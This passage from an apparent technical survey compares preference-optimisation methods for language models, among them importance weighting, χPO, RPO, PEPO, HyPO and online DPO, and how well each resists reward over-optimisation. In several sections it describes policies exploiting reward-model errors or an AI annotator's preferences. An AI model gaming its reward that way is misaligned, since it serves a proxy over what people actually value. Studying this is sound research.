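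The unmodified importance weights worked well in a demonstration with two-dimensional actions instead of text. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, became inaccurate as the policy moved, and true reward fell after an initial rise. Retraining the reward model with importance weights restored its accuracy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. The table gives win rates against the reference responses in each dataset, and the last column shows OCRM after three rounds. Alpaca-Farm is a set of chatbot instructions, which they limited to short examples.

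| Model and task | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, TL;DR | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, TL;DR | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% (GRPO) | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, Alpaca-Farm | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Alpaca-Farm | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

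OCRM did best in every row. It also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge. For Pythia 1B, the extra reward-model training increased the total time by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes.

Importance weighting may have contributed little to this gain. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the denominator of each weight with a mixture of 90% of the fine-tuned model's probability and 10% of the current policy's, then raised the weight to the power η = 0.001 to control variance. The mixture caps each weight at 10, which the exponent reduces to about 1.002. A pair that had become e^100 times less likely would still keep about 90% of its weight. The corrected reward models in the main experiments therefore trained on almost evenly weighted data. They describe this setting as roughly the geometric mean of the token ratios for 106-token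 responses, but that would require an exponent of 1/106, about nine times as large.

The ablations on Pythia 1B raise the same doubt. Moving the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, without retraining the reward model, increased PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. These figures come from single runs, and repeated runs in the main experiments varied by about 2 or 3 points. Varying η from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend, even though the largest value makes the weights far more uneven than the smallest.

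Ackermann and colleagues found that ordinary PPO with a smaller β did not match their method, so a weaker KL penalty does not fully explain the method's advantage. Retraining may also help because a new reward model makes different mistakes, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit. Their ablations do not include retraining with equal weights, which would test this, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the weighting.

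This method, too, needs the denominator of the importance weight, which is the probability of each stored response under the model that generated it. Ackermann and colleagues had these probabilities because they generated the data themselves.

### Weighting the choice within a pair

Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO) is an earlier use of importance sampling, which avoids the problem by changing what counts as a sample. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* takes the two stored responses as given and treats the choice between them as the action. The policy makes this choice with probability

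π^p(y_w) = π(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x))

and receives a reward when it agrees with the label. Each stored pair provides both possible choices, so the data-collecting distribution gives each one probability ½. The denominator is therefore known exactly, and a weight can never exceed 2.

This removes the variance problem, but it doesn't correct for which responses are in the dataset, since that still depends on the model that wrote them. MPO also gives almost no weight to a pair whose rejected response is much more probable than the chosen one, whereas DPO gives wrongly ranked pairs the most weight. MPO's gradient is proportional to π^p(1 − π^p), which is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when the rejected one is e^20 times as likely.

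MPO limits drift with a term that keeps the supervised fine-tuning examples likely, instead of a KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it does not need the reference model during training. Its mean benchmark accuracy was 3.7 points higher than the supervised fine-tuned model's and close to DPO's.

### Weighting individual tokens

DPO sums log-ratios over all the tokens in a response and weights them equally. If a preferred answer is correct apart from one wrong date, DPO still pushes up the probability of that date. *TIS-DPO* (2024) addresses this with token-level importance sampling. Equal weighting would be correct for an ideal dataset in which every token of a preferred response has the same expected reward, and likewise every token of a rejected one. No such dataset exists, so TIS-DPO reweights the tokens in the real data to approximate the ideal.

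The weights require an estimate of each token's reward. TIS-DPO gets it from two contrasting language models, one that favours good responses (π⁺) and one that favours bad ones (π⁻):

w_t = k · exp( μ · clamp( log [π⁺(y_t|x, y_<t) / π⁻(y_t|x, y_<t)], L, U ) )

Here k sets the overall scale, and clamping keeps the log-ratio between L and U so that no token dominates. The constant μ is positive for preferred responses and negative for rejected ones. With k = 1 and μ = 1, a token with a probability of 0.6 under the good model and 0.3 under the bad one has a weight of 2. If the wrong date has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, its weight is 0.5. In a rejected response, with μ = −1, these weights would be 0.5 and 2 respectively. Each weight multiplies that token's log-ratio in the DPO loss.

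There are three ways to build the contrasting models:

- **Prompts.** The same model receives instructions to behave well or badly. This needs no extra training.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** One copy trains on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones.
- **DPO in both directions.** One copy trains on the original pairs and another on the pairs with their labels swapped.

TIS-DPO outperformed the baselines on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, and the version that used DPO in both directions gave the best results. Random or equal token weights did worse than the estimated ones, so it matters how the weights are distributed across tokens.

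These weights do not correct for drift, because the contrasting models stay fixed while the policy trains. A token's weight is the same at the start of training as after the policy has moved far from the data. If the weights come from a pair of DPO-trained models, they can also inherit errors in those models' implicit rewards, although clamping limits the effect. Better credit for individual tokens may still reduce some kinds of exploitation, but the published tests compare finished models and do not track quality as the policy drifts.

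### Weighting for deployment

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, consider a developer whose training data differ from the conditions in which people will use the model. The prompts, the responses or the preferences themselves may have changed. Their method, IW-DPO, weights each training example by

w = p_deploy(x, y₁, y₂, b) / p_train(x, y₁, y₂, b)

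where b is the preference label. Neither probability is known, but the developer has a small validation set from the deployment distribution. The ratio can be estimated from samples alone. Suppose, for instance, that a classifier learns to tell validation examples from training examples, with equal numbers of each. If it gives an example an 80% chance of being from the validation set, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

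Whole texts are too complex for IW-DPO to estimate weights reliably from a few examples, so it first reduces each example to either its DPO loss or the implicit rewards of its two responses. This discards information, so in the loss-based version, two examples with the same loss receive the same weight even if their content is very different.

One experiment used a training set that mixed helpful but harmful responses with helpful and harmless ones, when only the second kind was wanted. Others changed the subject matter from science fiction to science, or the labels from American to Indian cultural preferences. Lodkaew and colleagues report an overall gain in win rate of about 4% over DPO, but a smaller gain in the cultural test. Performance fell as the shift grew more severe. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment Under Distribution Shifts* takes a related approach, using classifiers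 to score how well each training sample fits the target distribution of human preferences.

IW-DPO's target stays fixed during training, so the method does not itself address over-optimisation, but it does suggest a way around the unknown denominator. If responses sampled from the current policy replaced the validation set, the same kind of estimate could compare the policy with a mixture of unknown models. The developer would have to generate new samples as the policy changed, but would not need labels to compare only the responses. The estimate would become unreliable once the two sets of responses barely overlapped, as exact importance weights also do.

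The table compares the methods, including whether their developers measured over-optimisation directly.

| Method | What is weighted | Target distribution | Denominator | Variance control | Over-optimisation measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DAAs | Each pair's loss | Current policy | Reference model's probability | Cap on the weights | Yes, over two epochs |
| WPO | Each pair's loss | Current policy, approximately | None | Geometric mean over tokens | Yes, over five epochs |
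| OCRM | Each pair in the reward model's loss | Policy at the start of each round | Mostly the probability under the model that wrote the data | Very small exponent and a mixed denominator | Yes, gold score against KL divergence |
| MPO | The choice within a pair | The policy's own choice | ½ | Weights cannot exceed 2 | No |
| TIS-DPO | Each token's log-ratio | Ideal data with equal token rewards | None computed; two contrasting models supply the weight | Clamped log-ratio | No |
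| IW-DPO | Each example's loss | Deployment data | Not needed separately; samples give the ratio | Estimation from one or two numbers per example | No |

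## What do stronger regularisation and pessimism achieve?

Importance weights change how much each stored pair counts, but they add no information about responses missing from the data. Pessimistic methods account for this gap by assigning lower reward to responses that the data cover poorly, so the policy gains less by moving towards them.

### How well do the data cover a policy?

Theorists measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. If μ is the data-collecting policy, the coefficient of a policy π is

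C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ] = Σ_y π(y|x)² / μ(y|x)

averaged over prompts. It equals 1 when π matches μ, and it grows as π favours responses that μ rarely produces. It is also the average squared importance weight, so N/C(π) is the effective sample size used earlier.

Suppose the data-collecting policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. A policy that always chooses the first response has a coefficient of 1/0.5 = 2, while one that always chooses the third has 1/0.01 = 100. Single-policy concentrability is the coefficient of one particular policy, usually a good one that theorists compare the trained policy with. If the first response is the best, it is 2. All-policy concentrability is the largest coefficient among the policies that training could produce, which is 100 here.

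In a typical guarantee, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward is at most a multiple of √(C/n), where C is the coefficient and n is the number of pairs. A coefficient of 100 therefore requires 50 times as much data as a coefficient of 2 for the same bound.

Among 100 pairs, the third response appears about twice, and a lucky win could make it look like the best of the three. An algorithm that simply maximises estimated reward might then choose it every time. Preventing this requires enough data to judge the third response accurately, even though no good policy would use it. A pessimistic algorithm discounts the third response because it is rare, so it only needs enough data on the first response.

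A guarantee that depends only on single-policy concentrability therefore implies robustness to over-optimisation. The learned policy will be nearly as good as any policy the data covers well, however wrong the estimated rewards are elsewhere. If the reference model generated the data, its concentrability coefficient is 1, so training cannot make the policy much worse than the reference model it started from.

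The guarantee is weaker for policies far from the data. The coefficient C(π) is at least e^KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from μ, so it is at least 148 at 5 nats and at least 10¹³ at 30 nats. The guarantee can protect a policy from harm, but it gives almost no assurance of reaching good policies that far away. It also applies only to the policy that optimises the objective, not to the intermediate policies during training.

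### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that over-optimisation is avoidable even with limited data. They attribute it to existing algorithms' poor use of the data, and in particular to the KL penalty.

Suppose a reward model is exact except for one response, which it overrates by one point, and the reference model writes that response once in 10,000 attempts. The root-mean-square error ε over the reference model's responses is then 0.01. A policy that always writes the overrated response has an error of 1, which is 100 times as large. This factor of 100 is the square root of the policy's coefficient C(π), which is 10,000. In general, the average error under a policy π is at most ε√C(π).

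The KL divergence of this policy is only log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. At β = 0.05 the KL penalty is 0.46, so one point of false reward still outweighs it. The χ²-divergence, which Huang and colleagues define as half of C(π) − 1, gives a penalty of about 250 at the same β.

A χ²-divergence penalty works because it grows faster than the reward error it offsets. With a penalty of β·C(π), the false reward left after the penalty is at most ε√C − βC, which never exceeds ε²/(4β) however far the policy drifts. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference policy, so a KL penalty gives no comparable limit.

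### χPO

Huang and colleagues add the χ²-divergence to the KL penalty and repeat the DPO derivation. The result, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), changes one function in the loss. If t is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), then t + log t replaces log t:

L = −E[ log σ( β(t_w + log t_w) − β(t_l + log t_l) ) ]

The algorithm keeps the KL term because a χ² penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which breaks the derivation. It also clips the difference inside σ to the range [−2R, 2R], where R is the largest possible reward.

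The extra t in χPO penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. If β = 0.1 and a response's reward is one unit above that of a response with a ratio of 1, then log t must equal 10 under DPO, which gives a ratio of about 22,000. Under χPO, t + log t must equal 11, which gives a ratio of about 8.8. At β = 0.01, the ratios are about 3 × 10⁴³ for DPO and 96 for χPO.

χPO penalises decreases in probability about as much as DPO does, because log t dominates when t is small. At β = 0.1, a response whose reward is one unit lower than that of the response at ratio 1 falls to a ratio of 0.00005 under DPO and 0.00012 under χPO. χPO gives some protection against likelihood displacement. In the earlier example where B beats A and C never appears, its loss at β = 1 is 0.33 for the displaced policy and 0.22 for the policy that preserves the total probability of A and B, whereas DPO's loss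 is the same for both. But once the ratios of both stored responses are close to zero, χPO behaves almost exactly like DPO.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an example that has four responses and n training pairs. The reference model gives y₀ a probability of ½, y₁ and y₂ 1/(2n) each, and y₃ the rest. The true rewards are 0.5 for y₀, 1 for y₁, and 0 for y₂ and y₃. The algorithm chooses between two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of y₁ and y₂. There is about a 14% chance that neither y₁ nor y₂ appears in the data. Both functions then fit equally well, and the algorithm may pick the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies for n = 1,000.

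| Method | Probability of y₀ | Probability of y₂, the overrated response | Shortfall against always choosing y₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
| DPO, β = 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 0.03 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.003 |

A β of 0.15 gives roughly the best result DPO can achieve here. With a smaller β, DPO puts too much probability on y₂, and with a larger one it stays too close to the reference model, which often produces the worthless y₃.

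### What the χPO theorem requires

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy scales with √(C/n), where C is the concentrability of that policy alone. Earlier work they cite showed that DPO and PPO depend on all-policy concentrability, at least for simple linear policies.

The suitable β depends on the comparison policy's coefficient C, which a developer does not know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n removes the need to know C but replaces √C with C in the bound. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when rewards range from 0 to 5. Huang and colleagues regard such exponential factors as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error scales but not for predicting its size.

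Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The first, which IS-DAAs share, is that the reference model generated the stored responses. The second is that every policy that training could produce keeps its implicit rewards within a fixed range, on unseen responses as well as stored ones. Clipping does not ensure this, because it acts only on stored pairs. The flat directions of the loss allow a network to move most of its probability to unseen text, where its implicit reward can be so large that the bound is useless.

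Guarantees based on single-policy concentrability also depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption, under which human preferences follow a reward function. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer such a guarantee if preferences follow no reward function, in which case they may even be circular. They give an iterative version of χPO for that setting, but it needs data with broader coverage.

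### χPO in experiments

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR with three random seeds. GPT-4o compared the final policies' summaries with a baseline.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
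| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At β = 0.005, DPO collapsed and χPO did not, which is strong evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β. χPO also avoided the decline in the runs at β = 0.01 by Nguyen and colleagues.

At β = 0.05, however, χPO still over-optimised, though later and less than DPO, losing about 8 points between the second and fourth epochs. The best results of the two methods in the table are within a point of each other, which is less than the error, so the experiment shows that χPO is more robust but not that it reaches a higher peak. χPO also kept the policy much closer to the reference model at the same β, so DPO with a larger β might have closed some of the gap.

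### How a supervised loss becomes a form of pessimism

Developers often add a supervised loss on the preferred responses to keep DPO stable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give this habit a theoretical justification. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), minimises

L_RPO = L_DPO − ηβ · E[ log π(y_w|x) ]

where η sets the weight of the supervised term. It comes from a worst-case problem. For a given policy, find the reward function r that minimises

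η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) ) + L(r)

where L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the labels and "base" is a baseline policy whose responses the data cover well. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline. The minimum is low if some reward function rates the policy's responses far below the baseline's without contradicting the labels. That is hard for well-covered responses, because the labels pin down their rewards, and easy for unseen ones. The best policy is the one whose worst case is highest. Four steps turn this into the RPO loss:

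1. Swap the order of the two optimisations, so that the choice of policy comes first and the choice of reward function last.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is the closed-form solution π_r, and its KL-penalised reward is β log Z(x).
3. What remains is to choose r to minimise η · E_base[β log Z(x) − r(x, y)] + L(r).
4. Substitute r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The two log Z(x) terms cancel, leaving −ηβ · E_base[log π_r] plus a constant, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

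The third step explains the restraint on unseen responses. Z(x) sums over every possible response, so a high reward for any of them makes it larger. Minimising log Z(x) relative to the reward of the preferred responses therefore lowers the rewards of all other responses. DPO does not have this effect because Z(x) cancels out of its loss.

Liu and colleagues use a version of the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, in which the policy (1, 0, 0) has the same DPO loss as policies that mostly produce the unseen response. The supervised term is lowest when the preferred response has all the probability, so it favours (1, 0, 0). Changing β could not do this, because for a single pair β affects only the size of DPO's update, while the supervised term also changes the update's direction.

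The swap in the first step requires the set of reward functions to be convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Linear reward models meet this condition, but Huang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for language models. They show that without it RPO has no single-policy guarantee and fails in a version of their four-response example. The two candidate reward functions in that example are mirror images, so the supervised term has the same value for both and cannot discourage either. The cautious choice would be their average, which rates both unseen responses at 0.5, but it is not in the set.

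The experimental gains were small. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, based on Mistral and Gemma. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO beat DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but each figure comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of about 4 points. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the Mistral model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the Gemma model.

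Their direct evidence about over-optimisation is that preferred responses stayed more likely under RPO. The supervised loss directly rewards this higher likelihood, which does not reliably mean better output. In the summarisation runs by Nguyen and colleagues, RPO's quality rose and fell much as DPO's did at β = 0.01. This may be partly because the theory gives the supervised term a weight of ηβ, so lowering β weakens that term while also giving the policy more freedom to drift.

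### Distilling a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues bring back the explicit reward model but avoid reinforcement learning. They first fit a reward model r̂ to the preference data and use it to score the stored responses. They then train the policy so that its implicit rewards reproduce the differences between those scores:

L_distil = E[ ( r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) − β log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )² ]

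Training the policy to match a reward model's score differences gives every pair a finite target. If the reward model scores the responses 2 points apart and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a log-ratio gap of 20 and rises beyond it. IPO also has a finite target, but it is the same for every pair. With a reward model, the target can be much smaller for two nearly equal answers than for a good answer and a bad one. Developers can also regularise the reward model separately from the policy.

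The distillation loss uses no preference labels, so the pairs can come from any source. Fisch and colleagues prove that with sufficiently diverse pairs, distillation has the same solution as RLHF. With only the stored pairs, however, distillation constrains unseen responses no more than DPO does. Scoring responses takes much less compute than generating them, and developers can do it once before training.

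A single reward model may still be wrong, so the pessimistic version uses a family of reward models that are all plausible given the labels. It maximises the policy's improvement over the reference model, as measured by whichever reward model gives the lowest estimate. Suppose three reward models estimate one policy's improvement at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and another's at 2.5, 2.0 and −0.5. The second policy has the higher average, but the first scores higher on the pessimistic objective because its lowest estimate is 0.8 rather than −0.5. Fisch and colleagues show that this objective is equivalent to ordinary distillation with an additional KL term.

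On unbiased preference data, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO. It did significantly better when the data were biased, and the pessimistic version was particularly effective. This comparison tests robustness to misleading data, but it doesn't show that quality stays level as training continues.

### PEPO

χPO and RPO both need to know something about the model that wrote the data. χPO takes the reference model as that model, and RPO needs a baseline that the data cover. On datasets such as UltraFeedback, χPO's assumption is false. A response can be rare under the reference model and common in the data, and χPO will then distrust it for no good reason.

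Barla and colleagues showed in a problem with three actions that χPO can choose a worse action when the reference model differs from the policy that collected the data. The data-collecting policy chose the best action 93% of the time, which gives a coefficient of 1.08. The reference model chose it only 0.025% of the time, which gives a coefficient of 4,000. χPO treated the high estimate for the best action as unreliable and chose a worse one. When the reference model matched the data-collecting policy, χPO did well.

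Their own method, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models, which requires no knowledge of where the responses came from. It has three parts:

- **Separate training.** PEPO splits the preference pairs into L disjoint subsets and trains one policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. All the policies share a frozen base model and differ only in their LoRA adapters.
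- **Worst-case aggregation.** For each response, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, then rescales the results to sum to one.
- **Sampling.** The rescaling constant is a sum over every possible response, so PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability divided by that policy's own.

Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). The lowest values are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05, which sum to 0.75. Rescaled, they become 0.8, 0.13 and 0.07. The response on which the policies agree gains probability, and the other two lose it relative to a simple average. The sum of 0.75 is also the share of draws that PEPO accepts. (The full formula first multiplies each policy's probabilities by a constant for the prompt, because implicit rewards are comparable between policies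 only up to such a constant.)

The modified DPO loss adds a positive number λ to z inside σ, which lowers the reward gap that each policy has to reach. In the theory, λ depends on how often a comparison appears in the data. For example, a response that won 8 of 10 comparisons is treated as having won 8 of 12, which reduces the estimated reward gap from 1.39 to 0.69.

### The PEPO theorem and its distance from practice

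Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee with single-policy concentrability for the tabular setting, in which each prompt and response has its own parameter. The shortfall is at most of the order of

√( C · e^R · |X| · |A|² / N )

where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| the number of possible responses and N the number of pairs. The coefficient C is relative to the true data-collecting policy, which the developer does not have to know. A second bound shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/(βN), when the penalty is strong and coverage is good.

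χPO and PEPO each have the tighter bound in some cases. Barla and colleagues calculate that if C is unknown, χPO needs data in proportion to C²·|X|·|A| in the same setting and RPO in proportion to C⁴·|X|·|A|, leaving aside the reward range. PEPO needs data in proportion to C·|X|·|A|². PEPO therefore needs less data than χPO only if C exceeds the number of possible responses, so for a well-covered policy χPO's bound is tighter when its assumptions hold.

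Language models are far outside the tabular setting. Each post has about 10¹⁴¹ possible 30-token summaries, so |A|² is about 10²⁸², and no dataset is large enough to make the bound informative. The theorem also requires at least 3.5 · log(|X|·|A|²/δ) policies, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With a δ of 5%, that is about 2,300 policies for the posts in TL;DR, and 19 even for a single prompt with three responses. The language-model experiments used two to four policies and a constant λ of 0.1.

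According to Barla and colleagues, the main open problem is handling general policies when the data-collecting policy is unknown. χPO has a theorem for general policies, but it requires the data-collecting policy to be known. PEPO drops that requirement, but its theorem doesn't cover general policies.

### The cost at generation

Training PEPO takes about as much computation as DPO, since each policy trains on only its share of the pairs. With four GPUs working in parallel, an epoch for the Llama model took 0.9 hours instead of 3.6.

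Generation takes a lot of compute. As training continued, the policies disagreed more and the acceptance rate fell towards zero. The sampler then often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, and evaluating 805 prompts took roughly 80 hours on an A100 GPU. Barla and colleagues therefore used a token-level version for their main results. At each step, this version takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each possible next token, then rescales. It cut the evaluation to 1.25 hours, though every policy still has to process every token.

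Barla and colleagues argue that the token-level version is even more pessimistic and keeps the guarantee, but their proof has a gap. The optimal policy for their token-level reward multiplies the lowest token probabilities along a whole response and rescales once, at the end. Rescaling at each step gives a different policy. Suppose two policies each begin an answer with A or B with equal probability. After A, they agree completely. After B, one gives two continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Rescaling once starts the answer with A 83% of the time, because B leads to disagreement, while rescaling at each step keeps A and B at 50%. The token-level version reacts to disagreement about the next token but does not make openings that lead to later disagreement less likely.

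PEPO also produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so it suits the last stage of a training pipeline but cannot provide the starting point for another.

### Does PEPO work better?

Barla and colleagues compared the token-level version with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised loss, all trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows each method's win rate at its best epoch against the model before preference training.

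| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

PEPO leads χPO by 5.4 and 4.4 points. Each lead is about two and a half times its standard error, so the choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain it. But every result comes from one seed, so the error bars don't include variation between training runs. Choosing the best epoch on the test prompts also somewhat inflates the scores of all three methods.

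The supervised baseline may have been weaker than it should have been. Barla and colleagues applied the supervised loss to both preferred and rejected responses, to estimate the data-collecting policy, whereas Liu and colleagues applied it only to preferred ones. Including the rejected responses would partly train the policy to imitate answers that GPT-4 had scored lower.

With enough policies in the ensemble, PEPO's win rate rose over successive epochs and then levelled off, while DPO's rose and then fell. However, comparing them by epoch favours PEPO. Every run used batches of 64 pairs, so with three policies (L = 3), each took a third as many steps per epoch as DPO. PEPO's policies might decline later than DPO because they had trained less. Plotting win rate against steps would help show whether PEPO prevents the decline or only delays it.

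It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from pessimism. Combining several models often helps even without a worst-case rule, so a plain average of the same policies would be the natural control. One of Barla and colleagues' variants scores each response by the average probability minus η times the standard deviation across policies. In theory, η should be √(L − 1) for L policies, or about 1.4 for three, but 0.1 worked better in practice. That setting is much closer to averaging than to taking the worst case, which suggests that averaging may account for some of the gain.

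### Loosening the anchor

χPO, RPO and PEPO all make the policy more cautious. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, improved on DPO by making it less so for some pairs. They focus on pairs in which the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. They call these pairs "pessimistic", which has nothing to do with caution about poorly covered responses.

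DPO's loss depends on Δ − Δ_ref, where Δ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference model. Suppose Δ_ref is −3, Δ has risen to −1 and β is 1. The rejected response is still more likely under the policy, but because Δ is 2 higher than Δ_ref, the weight on DPO's update has already dropped to σ(−2) = 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

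Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref). In the example, this raises the weight to σ(1) = 0.73, six times its value under DPO. If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, HyPO is identical to DPO. The change would still be needed with a better reference model, because about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had a negative Δ_ref even under a model already trained on preferences.

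Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on general instruction benchmarks. This is a substantial gain, though a relative figure can make it sound larger than it is, since a rise from 20% to 28% would be a 40% improvement.

The failure described in the HyPO paper is partly an intended effect of the KL penalty. Suppose raters would choose the preferred response nine times in ten, β is 0.1 and Δ_ref is −30. The RLHF optimum raises the log-probability difference Δ by (log 9)/0.1, or about 22, to −8, so the rejected response is still about 3,000 times as likely as the preferred one. HyPO's target is +22, which allows 30 nats more drift on that pair. A smaller β would also have reversed the ranking.

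This result is consistent with the case for pessimism, because HyPO pushes harder on responses that raters have directly compared, while pessimism is meant to restrain the policy where no comparison exists. A uniform KL penalty penalises a well-supported change as much as an unsupported one of the same size. The risk with HyPO is that the extra drift carries over to unseen responses through shared parameters. Its choice of pairs could also introduce a length bias, because Δ_ref sums over tokens and a preferred response may have the lower log-probability only because it is longer. HyPO would then push hardest on pairs that train the policy to write longer responses.

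## Does fresh data from the current model remove the problem?

Importance sampling uses old responses to estimate what training on the policy's own responses would do. Developers who can generate responses from the policy during training can train on them directly. This usually produces a better policy, but it doesn't remove over-optimisation, because something still has to judge the new responses.

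### Online DPO and its costs

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, turned DPO, IPO and SLiC into online methods by repeating three steps:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask another language model, the annotator, which is better.
3. Update the policy on that pair with the usual loss.

The update treats the sampled responses and the annotator's choice as fixed. IS-DAAs are designed to reproduce the resulting loss from stored pairs by using importance weights, which are unnecessary when the responses are sampled from the current model.

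The policy was PaLM 2-XS, an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. On TL;DR, offline DPO's win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model fell sharply at around step 3,500, while online DPO's kept rising. With a batch size of 128, offline DPO had trained on 448,000 pairs by then. If the dataset had the usual 92,000 pairs, that is almost five passes through it, so ordinary overfitting may explain part of the decline.

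Online DPO beat offline DPO when each was at its best checkpoint, as well as late in training. Human raters comparing the best checkpoints on TL;DR preferred online DPO's summary 64% of the time and offline DPO's 8%, and the rest were ties. The online versions of IPO and SLiC had similar leads.

These comparisons change the labels as well as the responses, since offline DPO used human labels and online DPO used labels from PaLM 2-L. With Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons when PaLM 2-L was the annotator, 47% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. Fresh responses with weak labels therefore did worse than old responses with human labels. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained on labels from PaLM 2-XS still beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

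A policy can also exploit its annotator by learning what the annotator rewards at the expense of what people value. Online DPO produced significantly longer responses, although human raters still preferred them to other methods' responses of the same length. When Guo and colleagues told the annotator to favour very short answers on the helpfulness task, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the supervised model's 3.19.

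Generating and judging responses takes a lot of computation. A run of 12,000 steps at this batch size needs about 3 million responses, and the annotator has to judge each pair in both orders because the order can affect its choice. Human labellers could not keep up with this volume. Guo and colleagues saw the policy's behaviour change noticeably only after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples.

Iterative DPO is a compromise in which developers fit a preference model to the stored pairs, generate several responses per prompt from the current policy, and use the preference model to pick the best and worst. They then train on these new pairs with DPO and repeat the process for a few rounds.

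### Online and offline training from the same labels

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested online training without giving it a better labeller. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model labelled four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policies trained directly on these labels using IPO. For the online policies, the researchers fitted a proxy preference model to the same labels and used it to rank fresh pairs of responses. Most of the policies and proxies had 770 million parameters. The online policies therefore saw new responses without getting new information about the gold model's preferences.

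Online and offline training both over-optimised, with the win rate rising and then falling on every dataset as KL divergence grew. But online training generally achieved a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Better tuning can't explain online training's advantage, because Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, β and training length for the offline runs but used one configuration for the online runs.

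The online decline resembles over-optimisation in classical RLHF. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's fresh pairs fell during training, as those pairs became less like the ones the proxy had learned from.

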